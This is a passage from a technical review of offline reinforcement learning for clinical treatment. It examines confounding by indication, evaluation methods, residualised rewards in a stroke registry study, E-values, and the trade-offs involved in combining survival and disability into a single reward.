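Researchers who defend learning from records accept much of this criticism and have changed their methods. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records, which counteracts the tendency to prefer a treatment because a few patients who received it happened to do well. Other algorithms forbid such actions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, advise using records mainly to refine existing practice, because a policy close to what doctors already do can be evaluated on more patients, since more of them were treated as it recommends.

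The most thorough example is PROP-RL, a procedure for learning and checking policies. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan by patients who had needed extra oxygen on arrival. The policy specified each day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove excess fluid. They learned the policy from stays in 2015–2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays in 2019.

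They split the earlier data into training and validation sets in ten different ways and chose settings that did well across all of them. They chose how to group patients' conditions in the same way, whereas earlier researchers had often fixed the grouping after a single split. They rejected any policy whose effective sample size was below 10% of the validation set. They also had the policy defer to the doctors wherever its choice would make little difference to the estimated outcome.

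Of the final 60 patient conditions, the policy deferred to the doctors in 36, recommended their more common choice in 22 and went against it in two. The effective sample size was 3,168, or 47% of the test set, compared with less than 1% for the sepsis policy of Gottesman and colleagues. Deferring explains much of this, because the factor in the weight is exactly 1 wherever the policy copies the doctors' mix of choices. When Lee and colleagues removed the option to defer, no policy passed the 10% threshold. The problem was also easier than sepsis, with two options a day for at most eight days instead of 25 options at each of 18 steps.

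The estimated benefit was correspondingly modest. Mortality in the whole test set fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the 95% interval for the reduction just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays with either of the two conditions where the policy opposed the majority, mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The effective sample size for those stays was 550, so the 2.2% estimate is based on the equivalent of about 12 deaths.

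Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three other methods: FQE, a simulation built from the records, and a doubly robust estimate, which combines a fitted model with importance weights. All three showed similar improvements. This is better evidence than a single score because the methods have different weaknesses. Importance sampling is less reliable when few patients received treatment that matches the policy, while FQE and simulation are less reliable when the fitted model is wrong. But all four methods use the same records, so none would reveal a systematic error in them, such as measurements paired with the wrong treatment times, or an unrecorded influence on the doctors' decisions.

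This matters in the two conditions where the policy always recommended the diuretic but doctors gave it only about a third of the time. The patients tended to have signs of excess fluid, which are a reason to give the drug, and mildly impaired kidneys, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have made doctors hesitate. If doctors gave the diuretic mainly to patients who looked well enough to tolerate it, those patients would have died less often than the others even if the drug did nothing, and all four methods could have overestimated its benefit.

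## Whether the treatment or the patient's condition produced the outcome

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. A treatment can therefore look harmful in hospital records even if it does nothing. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, a treatment has no effect. Half of the patients are mildly ill, and 5% of them die. The other half are severely ill, and 40% of them die. Doctors treat 10% of the mildly ill patients and 80% of the severely ill ones.

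| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 900 | 325 (36%) | 1,100 | 125 (11%) |

Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, and has no information about how ill each patient was. It will learn to avoid the treatment, because 36% of treated patients die, compared with 11% of the others. More data would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. Even if the treatment cut every patient's risk of death by a quarter, 27% of treated patients would die, so the treatment would still look harmful.

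The same error makes the learned policy, which withholds a harmless treatment, appear to halve mortality. Under the doctors' policy, 22.5% of all patients die, but the raw records suggest that only 11% would die if nobody received the treatment.

### Severity missing from the state

The problem disappears if the state records severity correctly. The learner then compares treated and untreated patients who are equally ill, and finds no difference in either group. To estimate what would happen if everyone received action *a*, it averages over the levels of severity *X*:

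$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]=\sum_x P(X=x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a,\,X=x]$$

Here *Y*(*a*) is the outcome under action *a*. In the example, this gives 22.5% mortality with or without the treatment.

Real states are coarser, so one state can include both sicker and healthier patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes how the learner then chooses the lower level of treatment for all of them. That study added the previous 12 hours of fluids and vasopressors to the state. Two patients with the same blood pressure may be in very different condition if only one of them needs a drug to maintain it.

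Adjusting for an imperfect measure of severity can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose the records in the example misclassify 20% of mild patients as severe and 20% of severe patients as mild. Adjusting for recorded severity then gives 34% mortality with the treatment and 14% without it, which removes only about a fifth of the bias.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated dosing task in which the right dose depended on a hidden sensitivity to the drug. A policy that adjusted for a noisy measure of this sensitivity still earned high rewards under strong confounding. But the measure was accurate, with errors of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

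Treatment can also hide a risk. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to receive intensive care, so a model that predicts deaths can learn that asthma is protective. The review also describes a simulation with hidden confounders in which a learned policy recommended stopping treatment for a patient with dangerously low glucose, because the other vital signs were normal.

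End-of-life care can also distort what a model learns from patient records. Doctors sometimes withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, so the recorded dose falls while lactate is high. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained a model to predict doctors' doses from patients' measurements and earlier doses. When they raised test patients' lactate values and left everything else unchanged, the model reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, where sepsis guidelines call for more. A second model, without access to earlier doses, increased treatment by about 10%. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) nevertheless gave the first model the higher score, 65.3 against 63.4.

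A learner rewarded for survival might make the opposite mistake. Patients usually die after doctors withdraw support, so the records make continued treatment look better than it is. Comfort care could plausibly explain the first model's behaviour, but Ren and Liao could not check this because their data did not include the goals of care. Their two models also had different training objectives, so hiding the earlier doses may not be what fixed the problem.

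### The Korean stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, by Kihun Rhee of the South Korean medical AI company JLK, is the most detailed study of how confounding can produce a false improvement. It uses a registry of stroke patients at 20 hospitals, and its main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018. The policy chose which drugs to give after an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. It chose from six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and cholesterol-lowering statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

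The final reward came from the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, three months after the stroke:

$$r=-\frac{\mathrm{mRS}}{6}-0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{death}]+0.1\,\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{mRS}\le 1]$$

The reward was 0.1 if the patient had no symptoms and −1.3 if the patient died. Neurological improvement in the first 24 hours added a smaller reward, but that measurement was missing for about 80% of patients, in which case it counted as zero.

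Rhee tested five families of algorithm and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. Rhee first compared the five families using the same reward and found no evidence that any of them outperformed the doctors. The later comparison of reward designs used only conservative Q-learning.

With the standard reward, FQE estimated the learned policy's value at 0.0069 above that of the doctors' policy (*p* = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty of 0.2 for early neurological deterioration, the gain rose to 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002). That is a tiny gain, about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale (one point equals 0.167), but many researchers would have reported it as a success.

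To test the gain, Rhee replaced the final reward with a residualised one, which subtracts the patient's expected outcome:

$$r_{\text{res}}=-\frac{\mathrm{mRS}-\hat m(X)}{6}$$

The prognosis *m̂*(*X*) is the score that a separate model predicts from the patient's baseline features, without the treatments. The model made each prediction without having trained on that patient, and it explained 70% of the variation in scores. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 gets a residualised reward of +0.167, while a patient with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2 gets −0.167, even though the second patient has the better raw score. Residualising shrank the correlation between the reward and severity on admission from −0.52 to −0.05.

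Rhee residualised the deterioration penalty in the same way, by subtracting each patient's predicted risk of deterioration. The estimated gains were as follows:

| Final reward | Deterioration penalty | Gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard | Raw | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Residualised | None | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
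| Residualised | Raw | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Residualised | Residualised | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

With both parts residualised, the remaining gain of 0.0025 was compatible with no improvement (*p* = 0.291). Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. The reward reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as what the treatment did, so the evaluation counts some of the difference in initial illness as an effect of the policy.

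The same pattern appeared when the outcome was disability after one year, in 35,744 patients. A gain of 0.0133 (*p* = 0.001) became a loss of 0.0004 (*p* = 0.843) once prognosis was subtracted from the reward. The result therefore does not depend on the three-month outcome, but this is not independent confirmation, because the patients came from the same registry and most were also in the main analysis.

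### Why the estimate fell

In theory, subtracting the prognosis should not change the comparison at all. The prognosis depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, and both policies start with the same patients. If *V*(π) is the value of a policy when the final reward is simply −mRS/6, its value under the residualised reward is

$$V_{\text{res}}(\pi)=V(\pi)+\frac{\gamma}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat m(X)]$$

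The last term is the same for every policy, like the constant −Φ(*s*₀) in reward shaping, so it cancels when we subtract the value of the doctors' policy from the learned policy's. The subtraction is a useful stress test because if adequate data and a sound evaluation give different gains for the same policy before and after it, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

But it does not identify the cause. The prognosis model used 743 features and the learner's state only 421, so the raw reward could reflect differences in severity that FQE could not adjust for. That would be ordinary confounding by indication. If treatment were unrelated to severity among patients in the same state, severity in the reward would add noise but no bias. Rhee treats reward-embedded confounding as a separate pathway, but it may be better understood as confounding by indication, described in terms of the reward.

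Other causes are possible. FQE may have fitted the large differences in prognosis poorly. Retraining the learner on each new reward also changed the policy. The three-month residualised reward left out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery. The one-year comparison avoids this last problem because neither of its rewards included those terms.

Rhee used a two-by-two comparison to separate the two parts of the reward, crossing a raw or residualised final reward with a raw or residualised deterioration penalty. Residualising only the final reward lowered the estimated gain from +0.0101 to −0.0065, and residualising the penalty as well raised it to +0.0025. Rhee reports the initial drop as 218.6% of the total change, a figure above 100% because the second step partly reversed the first. Such large swings are a reason to distrust both the original +0.0101 and the final +0.0025.

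### What the subtraction can remove

Residualising can also remove part of a real treatment effect. If the treatment in the opening example lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points in both groups, a prognosis model trained on these patients will predict 36.8% mortality for severe patients, not the 40% expected without treatment, because most of them were treated. Since the prediction already includes part of the benefit, subtracting it from the outcomes leaves a difference of only 2 points between all treated and all untreated patients, half the true effect.

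Rhee calculated that the subtraction would remove at most 27% of a real statin effect. Adding artificial effects to the data and trying to recover them gave a loss of 24% to 26%. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the gain with the residualised final reward from 0.0033 to 0.0045, still less than 3% of a Rankin point. But the calculation assumes that statins help every patient equally, and the policy also chose among other drugs.

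The loss could be greater if the prognosis model used information from after treatment began. Rhee describes the model's features as available on admission. However, the model and the learner's state were built from the same starting list of variables, which included discharge severity, discharge disability and length of stay. The study's appendix lists these among the variables removed for the learner's state, but doesn't mention removing them for the prognosis model. If they stayed in, the prognosis would partly reflect the effects of hospital treatment, and subtracting it would remove some of what the study set out to measure.

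Rhee calls the residualised reward a diagnostic stress test and not a causal estimate, which seems right. The study could reliably detect a gain of about 0.006 with this reward, so it may have missed a smaller one. Over 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, already received an anticoagulant, which left little room for improvement. The endpoint may also have been wrong, because these drugs mainly prevent further strokes, and a disability score after three months may barely reflect that.

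A simpler analysis, without reinforcement learning, compared patients discharged with statins to those discharged without them. Subtracting the prognosis reduced the apparent benefit by 75%, or by 90% among patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. In the full group, a statistically significant benefit of about 0.05 Rankin points remained. The study gives good reason to doubt the original gain but does not show that better drug choices are impossible.

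### An E-value of 18.37

Before subtraction, the gain of 0.0101 had passed a common check for confounding, the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the weakest association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. If the confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by RR_UD and is RR_EU times as common among treated patients, it can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most

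$$B=\frac{RR_{UD}\,RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD}+RR_{EU}-1}$$

Setting both associations equal to *E*, and *B* equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the opening example, the risk ratio is 3.18 and the E-value is 5.8. Severe illness multiplies the risk of death by 8 and is 4.9 times as common among treated patients, so *B* is 3.29, enough to explain the whole difference. The E-value may still sound reassuring, because VanderWeele and Ding consider it uncommon for a variable to have even a two- or threefold association with both treatment and outcome.

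The E-value for the stroke policy was 18.37. *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions*, a CRAN guide to software for these calculations, gives an E-value of 20.95 for the link between smoking and lung cancer in a classic study. A gain of only 0.06 of a Rankin point is unlikely to be almost as hard to explain by unmeasured confounding.

Rhee's explanation is that E-values concern unmeasured confounders, whereas severity was measured and entered through the reward. This is partly right, because interpreting an E-value assumes that the adjustment for measured confounders has worked. But there is also a problem with the calculation. The formula requires a risk ratio, which Rhee obtained by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. More data shrink the standard error, so the same small gain would produce an ever larger E-value. VanderWeele and Ding say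 that a larger sample alone cannot make an E-value arbitrarily large.

Rhee acknowledges that this conversion is non-standard and probably too high. Under other assumptions about how many of the 15 evaluation runs were independent, it gives 36 or 302. For a continuous outcome, VanderWeele and Ding use

$$RR\approx e^{0.91d}$$

where *d* is the difference divided by the outcome's standard deviation. The Rankin score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 on the scale of the reward, so *d* is about 0.036 and the E-value about 1.2. This is rough, since the reward included other terms and the formula was made for comparing treatments, not policies. Even so, it suggests that a very weak confounder could explain the gain, so a standard E-value would have raised doubts immediately.

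In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) discuss how researchers misuse the measure and recommend also calculating it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. For the stroke policy under the standard reward, this second E-value is about 1.02. They add that when several important confounders are unmeasured, even a large E-value is little evidence of causation.

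### Adjustment for recorded differences

The usual solution is to compare patients who are alike in everything recorded before treatment, by grouping them, weighting them or fitting a model of the outcome. As with off-policy evaluation, the records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, similar patients must sometimes have received each treatment, and any model must be roughly correct.

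Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, recommend adjusting for any pre-treatment variable that affects the treatment, the outcome or both, except those that affect the outcome only through the treatment. Adjusting for those can amplify the bias from unmeasured confounders. Adjusting for a variable that the treatment itself changed can hide part of the treatment's effect. This is a problem in sepsis, where a lactate reading may be both a result of the last dose and a reason for the next one. FQE handles this by adjusting one step at a time, but it then needs complete records for every step.

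The stroke registry shows how adjustment can fail. Anticoagulants are the standard way to prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, but after adjustment, patients who received them appeared to have a 1 percentage point higher risk of recurrence than untreated patients (*p* = 0.019). Rhee attributes this to confounding by indication. The treated patients' initial strokes had been more severe, and there were only 527 untreated patients to compare them with.

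### Instruments

An instrument is something that affects which treatment a patient receives but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one hospital gives a drug to 90% of its patients and another to 70%, out of habit, and the first has 1 percentage point fewer strokes. Dividing the difference in strokes by the difference in treatment gives a reduction in stroke risk of 0.01 / 0.20, or 5 percentage points, among patients whose treatment depends on the hospital. This method doesn't require measuring how ill the patients were. But if the first hospital has fewer strokes because of better nursing, the method turns that 1-point difference into a false drug effect of 5 points.

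Rhee used hospitals' anticoagulant rates as an instrument for treatment among 6,458 patients with atrial fibrillation. The rates strongly predicted who received the drug. However, patients at high-rate and low-rate hospitals differed on 10 of 28 checks, so the rates were probably linked to the outcome in ways other than through the drug. The estimated effect also had an interval from −1.06 to 1.21, which would be too wide to be useful even if the instrument had been valid.

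### Bounds on hidden confounding

Researchers can instead accept that some confounding remains and calculate how much it could change the result. A common approach assumes that, between two patients with the same record, unrecorded factors change the odds of treatment by at most a multiple of Γ. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. When Γ is larger, the analysis gives a range for the policy's value. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a wide range means that unrecorded factors, such as a doctor's intuition, could account for the apparent benefit.

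These ranges quickly become uninformative over a long course of treatment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes demonstrations on sepsis care and on a trial for autistic children. The preferred policy remained better at a Γ above 5 if hidden factors affected only one decision, but the analysis stopped being informative at about 1.5 if they could affect every decision. The distortion can multiply at each step, and a factor of 1.5 compounds to almost 1,500 over 18 decisions. Even a Γ of 5 would not cover the opening example if severity were missing from the records, because a severe patient's odds of treatment were 36 times a mild patient's.

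Analysts also have to choose Γ, which sets how much hidden confounding the analysis allows for, without seeing the confounder. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) used a sepsis simulator and hid which patients had diabetes. Ignoring the confounding gave inaccurate estimates, especially for diabetic patients. When the analysis allowed for confounding, it used an approximate measure that overstated the confounding's strength, so it underestimated how much a better policy would help, particularly for patients without diabetes.

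### Randomisation

Random assignment prevents confounding by indication. If a coin toss decided treatment in the opening example, each group would contain about 500 mild and 500 severe patients, and about 22.5% of each group would die. Randomization balances severity on average even if nobody has measured it. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of systems that simulate how patients respond to treatment, concludes that policies learned from confounded records need prospective validation, because a faulty simulator can amplify the bias in its data.

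Randomising one decision shows only the effect of that decision. To evaluate a whole treatment policy, researchers must randomly assign patients to the policy or to usual care, or randomise at each decision. They still need thousands of patients to detect small differences between doses.

Subtracting a patient's predicted outcome from the actual outcome is much safer in a randomised trial. Treatment there does not depend on severity, so subtracting a prediction based only on information from before treatment removes noise without removing the average treatment effect. If the prediction explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, the trial would need only about 30% as many patients for the same precision.

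## Combining several outcomes into one reward

Most learning methods work with a single number, so a reward function that combines survival and disability has to specify how many extra cases of disability are worth accepting to save a life. A large randomised trial can show how a treatment affects each outcome, but it can't determine that trade-off.

### The weight that no data set contains

Suppose that 90% of patients survive on treatment A, and 30% of the survivors have a lasting disability. On treatment B, 85% survive and 10% of the survivors have the disability. For every 100 patients, A saves five more lives than B and leads to 18.5 more cases of disability.

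If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and disability costs *w*, the average rewards are

$$V(A)=0.90-0.27\,w,\qquad V(B)=0.85-0.085\,w$$

Treatments A and B have equal expected reward when *w* is 0.05 / 0.185, or about 0.27. A is better for anyone who thinks life with the disability is worth more than 73% as much as life without it, and B is better for anyone who thinks it is worth less than that. More data would make the percentages more precise but would not determine *w*, which depends on what people value.

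Policy-gradient methods multiply each update by the advantage, and Q-learning picks the action with the highest expected return, so both need a single number that ranks any two results. A is better on survival and B on disability, so neither ranks higher overall until someone chooses *w*.

Combining several outcomes into one number, which researchers call scalarisation, also gives some different results the same value. When *w* is 0.5, a treatment after which everyone survives with the disability scores the same as one that cures half the patients and kills the rest. The reward therefore provides no basis for choosing between them, though most patients would surely prefer one.

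### Weighted sums, limits and Pareto sets

A weighted sum like the one above assumes a constant exchange rate between outcomes, so the hundredth case of disability lowers the reward by as much as the first. Maximizing it can also mean passing over a reasonable compromise, such as a third treatment, C, on which 87% of patients survive and 20% of the survivors have the disability.

| Treatment | Survive | Survive with disability | Survive without disability |
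|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 27% | 63% |
| B | 85% | 8.5% | 76.5% |
| C | 87% | 17.4% | 69.6% |

C beats A only if *w* is above 0.31, and it beats B only if *w* is below 0.22, so no weight makes C the best of the three. Yet C saves more lives than B and causes less disability than A. Giving A to a random 40% of patients and B to the rest would match C's survival with slightly less disability (15.9%), so in theory nothing is lost by never choosing C. But outside a trial, few doctors would want to choose between two such different treatments at random.

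Another option is to set a limit on a harm and maximise the main goal within it. If at most 20% of patients may end up disabled, A is ruled out and C has the best survival of the remaining two. A common way to train such a policy is to solve

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\bigl[S(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-d)\bigr]$$

where *S* is the survival rate, *D* the disability rate and *d* the limit. In training, the weight λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it. The algorithm therefore finds the weight, and people choose *d* instead of *w*.

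A limit is usually easier to discuss with clinicians than a numerical weight for disability. But under a 20% limit, a disability rate of 19.9% is acceptable and 20.1% is not, however many lives the difference would save, and the policy earns no reward for reducing disability further once it is within the limit. Limits are probably better suited to harms that doctors would almost never accept, such as dangerously low blood sugar, than to harms they routinely weigh against benefits.

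Researchers can also postpone the choice. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set, and clinicians or patients can then pick from it. A, B and C all belong to the set here.

This assumes that someone is available to choose a policy and that the estimates are good enough to show which policies are dominated. The number of undominated policies also grows quickly with the number of goals. Among 100 policies whose scores on each goal are unrelated, about five would be undominated with two goals and about 44 with five.

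### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists estimate *w* by surveying people. In a time trade-off survey, a respondent might say ten years with a disability is as good as seven years in full health. That gives the disability a quality weight of 0.7, which corresponds to a *w* of 0.3 and favours B. A respondent who would give up only two of the ten years has a *w* of 0.2 and should prefer A.

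Multiplying the quality weight by the number of years lived gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Counting years can change which treatment is preferred. Suppose survivors without the disability live another 20 years, while those with it live only another 10, at a quality weight of 0.8. Treatment A then yields 14.8 QALYs per patient and B yields 16.0, so B is preferred, although the same respondent would prefer A if every survivor were counted as living equally long.

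The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) assumes that length of life can be multiplied by its quality, and that a year at a given quality is worth the same whoever lives it. The quality ratings depend on whom researchers ask, because people who have a disability often rate life with it higher than the general public does. Another objection is that QALYs give less credit for extending the life of a disabled person than for extending that of someone in full health. England's health service uses QALYs to decide which treatments to fund, while US law bars Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using them as a threshold for coverage.

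### Composite endpoints and ranked comparisons

Clinical trial designers have the same problem as reward designers, because a trial usually needs one main outcome. Many trials use a composite endpoint, which records an event if a patient has any of several bad outcomes. With death or disability as the composite, 37% of patients on A have an event, compared with 23.5% on B. B does clearly better on this measure, but only because the composite treats disability and death as equally bad, which is the same as setting *w* to 1.

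The win ratio, which Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced in 2012, is meant to reflect the outcomes' order of importance. It compares each patient on one treatment with each patient on the other, first on survival and then, if both survived, on disability. In 13.5% of pairs only the patient on A survives, and in 8.5% only the patient on B does. In another 5.4% both survive and the patient on A has less disability, and in 20.7% both survive and the patient on B has less. The remaining pairs are ties. B therefore wins 29.2% of pairs and A wins 18.9%, a win ratio of 1.55 in favour of B.

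Even if every comparison considers survival before disability, the treatment with more deaths can win overall, because a win on disability counts as much as a win on survival. Ranking the outcomes removes the explicit weights but leaves implicit ones, which depend on how often each kind of win occurs.

Pairwise comparisons can also produce a circular ranking, which is a serious problem for a learner searching for the best policy. For example, suppose three treatments are scored on a nine-point recovery scale. Patients on the first treatment score 2, 4 or 9 in equal proportions, those on the second score 1, 6 or 8, and those on the third score 3, 5 or 7. The first treatment beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairs of scores. Comparing every patient with one fixed reference group, such as patients under usual care,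 avoids the circle by giving each patient a single score, but a different reference group could change the order of the treatments.

### Weights in a tube-feeding system

Some weights can come from data if the outcome they apply to matters only because it affects another outcome. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for tube feeding on the records of 11,378 intensive care patients. The policy sets the amounts of calories, protein and water every four hours. Its final reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, as in the usual sepsis reward. Before the final reward, it earns rewards for keeping blood glucose, phosphate and sodium near the middle of their target ranges.

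If *u* is the distance from the middle of the range, divided by half the range's width, the reward for each measurement is

$$R(u)=\begin{cases}1-|u| & |u|\le 1\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{u^2+1}{2} & |u|>1\end{cases}$$

A value in the middle of the range scores 1, a value at the edge scores 0, and the penalty grows faster beyond the edge. The three measurements respond to feeding at different speeds, so the reward uses glucose over the next 4 hours, phosphate 8 to 16 hours later and sodium 12 to 24 hours later.

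Tan and colleagues gave the three measurements equal weights to avoid ranking them without evidence. But equal weights still determine how much of a change in one measurement offsets a change in another, and here that depends on the width of each target range. A glucose of 220 mg/dL and a sodium of 130 mmol/L are each outside their target range by half the range's width, so each scores −1.5 before a final rescaling. A glucose of 60 mg/dL also scores −1.5, although low blood sugar is usually a much more immediate danger than moderately high blood sugar.

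The researchers then scaled these rewards so that the median patient's total was a chosen fraction, λ, of the 15 points for survival. They tried six values:

| λ | Estimated mortality (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1% (±1.3) |
| 0.1 | 19.2% (±0.8) |
| 0.2 | 18.8% (±1.0) |
| 0.3 | 19.5% (±1.0) |
| 0.4 | 21.2% (±1.1) |
| 0.5 | 22.0% (±1.2) |

The figure for the doctors' own treatment was 22.8%. With no intermediate rewards, the policy barely improved on the doctors, and with large ones it lost most of its advantage. The goal was survival, and the laboratory values served only to help the algorithm learn, so the researchers could choose λ by its effect on mortality. If they had valued stable sodium for its own sake, they could not have used this table to decide how much weight to give it.

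The choice of 0.2 is also uncertain, because the intervals for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 overlap. The mortality figures come from a curve relating return to mortality among patients whom doctors treated. Patients with high returns may have been healthier to begin with, in which case a policy that raises the return would not lower mortality as much as the curve suggests.

### A penalty that seemed to backfire

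*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) studies a conflict between patients' interests. A strong antibiotic may cure one patient while encouraging resistant bacteria that later infect others. The simulated ward has 200 patients, and the policy chooses among three imaginary drugs each day for 30 days. The reward is a weighted sum of treatment success, resistance, cost and adverse effects.

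The weights are a poor guide to how much each part matters. For half of the simulated prescribers, treatment success and resistance have nearly equal weights, 1.9 and 1.8. But the treatment term includes a bonus of 15 for giving a severely ill patient the broad-spectrum drug, which is worth 28.5 points after weighting. The daily resistance penalty is about 3.7 points if 48% of bacteria are resistant, both in the patient and on average across the ward. Lee and Liu warn against reading the weights as a ranking, since the parts have different scales.

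The main policy did better than random prescribing. The average share of resistant bacteria at the end was 48.2%, compared with 62.6%, and the cure rate was 48.2%, compared with 32.9%. Three more policies used different multipliers on the resistance penalty. The one with the highest multiplier, 3.5, ended with more resistance and fewer cures than those with 0.2 and 1.5.

This policy almost stopped using the broad-spectrum drug. Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections then cleared slowly, which gave resistant bacteria more time to spread. The simulation's settings support this. Without treatment, a small population of resistant bacteria grows at about 0.45 per day. The narrow-spectrum drug kills them at 0.33 per day, the intermediate drug at 0.19 and the broad-spectrum drug at 0.50. Only the broad-spectrum drug kills them faster than they grow, so a policy that avoids it cannot clear a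 resistant infection. Real drugs may behave differently, and the researchers have not calibrated the model to any hospital.

However, a heavier penalty should not produce more of what it penalises if training finds the best policy. Let *P* be a policy's expected total penalty before the multiplier, and *G* its expected total from everything else. Suppose policy 1 is best with multiplier η₁ and policy 2 is best with a larger multiplier η₂. Then

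$$G_1-\eta_1P_1\ge G_2-\eta_1P_2,\qquad G_2-\eta_2P_2\ge G_1-\eta_2P_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (η₂ − η₁)(*P*₁ − *P*₂) ≥ 0, so *P*₂ cannot be larger than *P*₁.

Either the policy trained with the highest penalty did not maximise its own reward, or resistance on the last day is a poor guide to the total penalty, which accumulates daily. Lee and Liu trained only one policy at each setting, so a poor training run could explain the result. The experiment is still a useful warning that increasing a weight may not have the intended effect, but it does not show that penalising resistance is counterproductive.

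### Goals inferred from doctors' decisions

If nobody can write down the right weights, it may be possible to infer them from doctors' decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded actions and searches for a reward that would make them sensible. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017) proposed it as a more principled way to design rewards. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used it in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* to infer doctors' goals from treatment records that they describe as "presumably optimal".

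The records alone do not settle the answer. A reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Many methods therefore assume that doctors usually, but not always, choose the better option. For treatments A and B, a common version is

$$P(\text{choose }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[V(A)-V(B)]}}$$

where β measures how consistently doctors follow their own values. Suppose they choose A for 70% of patients. If β is 100, the implied *w* is 0.22. If β is 20, it is 0.04. The same decisions imply that disability matters a fair amount or hardly at all, depending on a number that the researcher has to assume. The calculation also supposes that doctors know the true survival rates. A doctor who overestimates A's survival would appear to care less about disability.

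Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied the idea to 14,012 patients. They chose which measurements the reward could include and let the algorithm infer the weights. The learned policy's estimated mortality depended heavily on the measurements chosen. It was 17.2% with blood pressure and lactate, 14.7% with blood oxygen and clotting time, and 11.3% with all four, compared with 14.5% for the doctors. Adding SOFA and a shorter version of it to those four raised the estimate to 12.2%.

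These estimates also come from a curve relating return to mortality, and each policy's return is based on a different reward. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which measurements belong in the reward. Yu and Huang included blood oxygen and clotting time because they were the strongest predictors of death, but a measurement can predict death without being a good target for treatment.

Using inverse reinforcement learning to improve on doctors is also in tension with how the method infers the reward, which is by assuming that their decisions are close to the best. Yu and Huang's policies generally recommended 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than doctors gave. If the inferred reward captured the doctors' goals, and they pursued those goals well, the best policy should look much more like their treatment. Doctors may have had the right goals and chosen the wrong doses, but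 such a large gap could equally mean that the inferred reward left out something they cared about.

### Preferences from discharge summaries

Another approach is to learn the reward from judgements of how treatment turned out. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each patient's course from 1 to 5, based on their hospital discharge summary. A rapid and possibly avoidable death scored 1, a prolonged and largely inevitable death scored 2, and survival scored 3 to 5, depending on recovery. The model also rated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment.

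A second model learned a reward for each treatment step from pairs of patients with different scores. If *R*ᵢ is the sum of the step rewards for patient *i*, the probability that patient *i* had the better course is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

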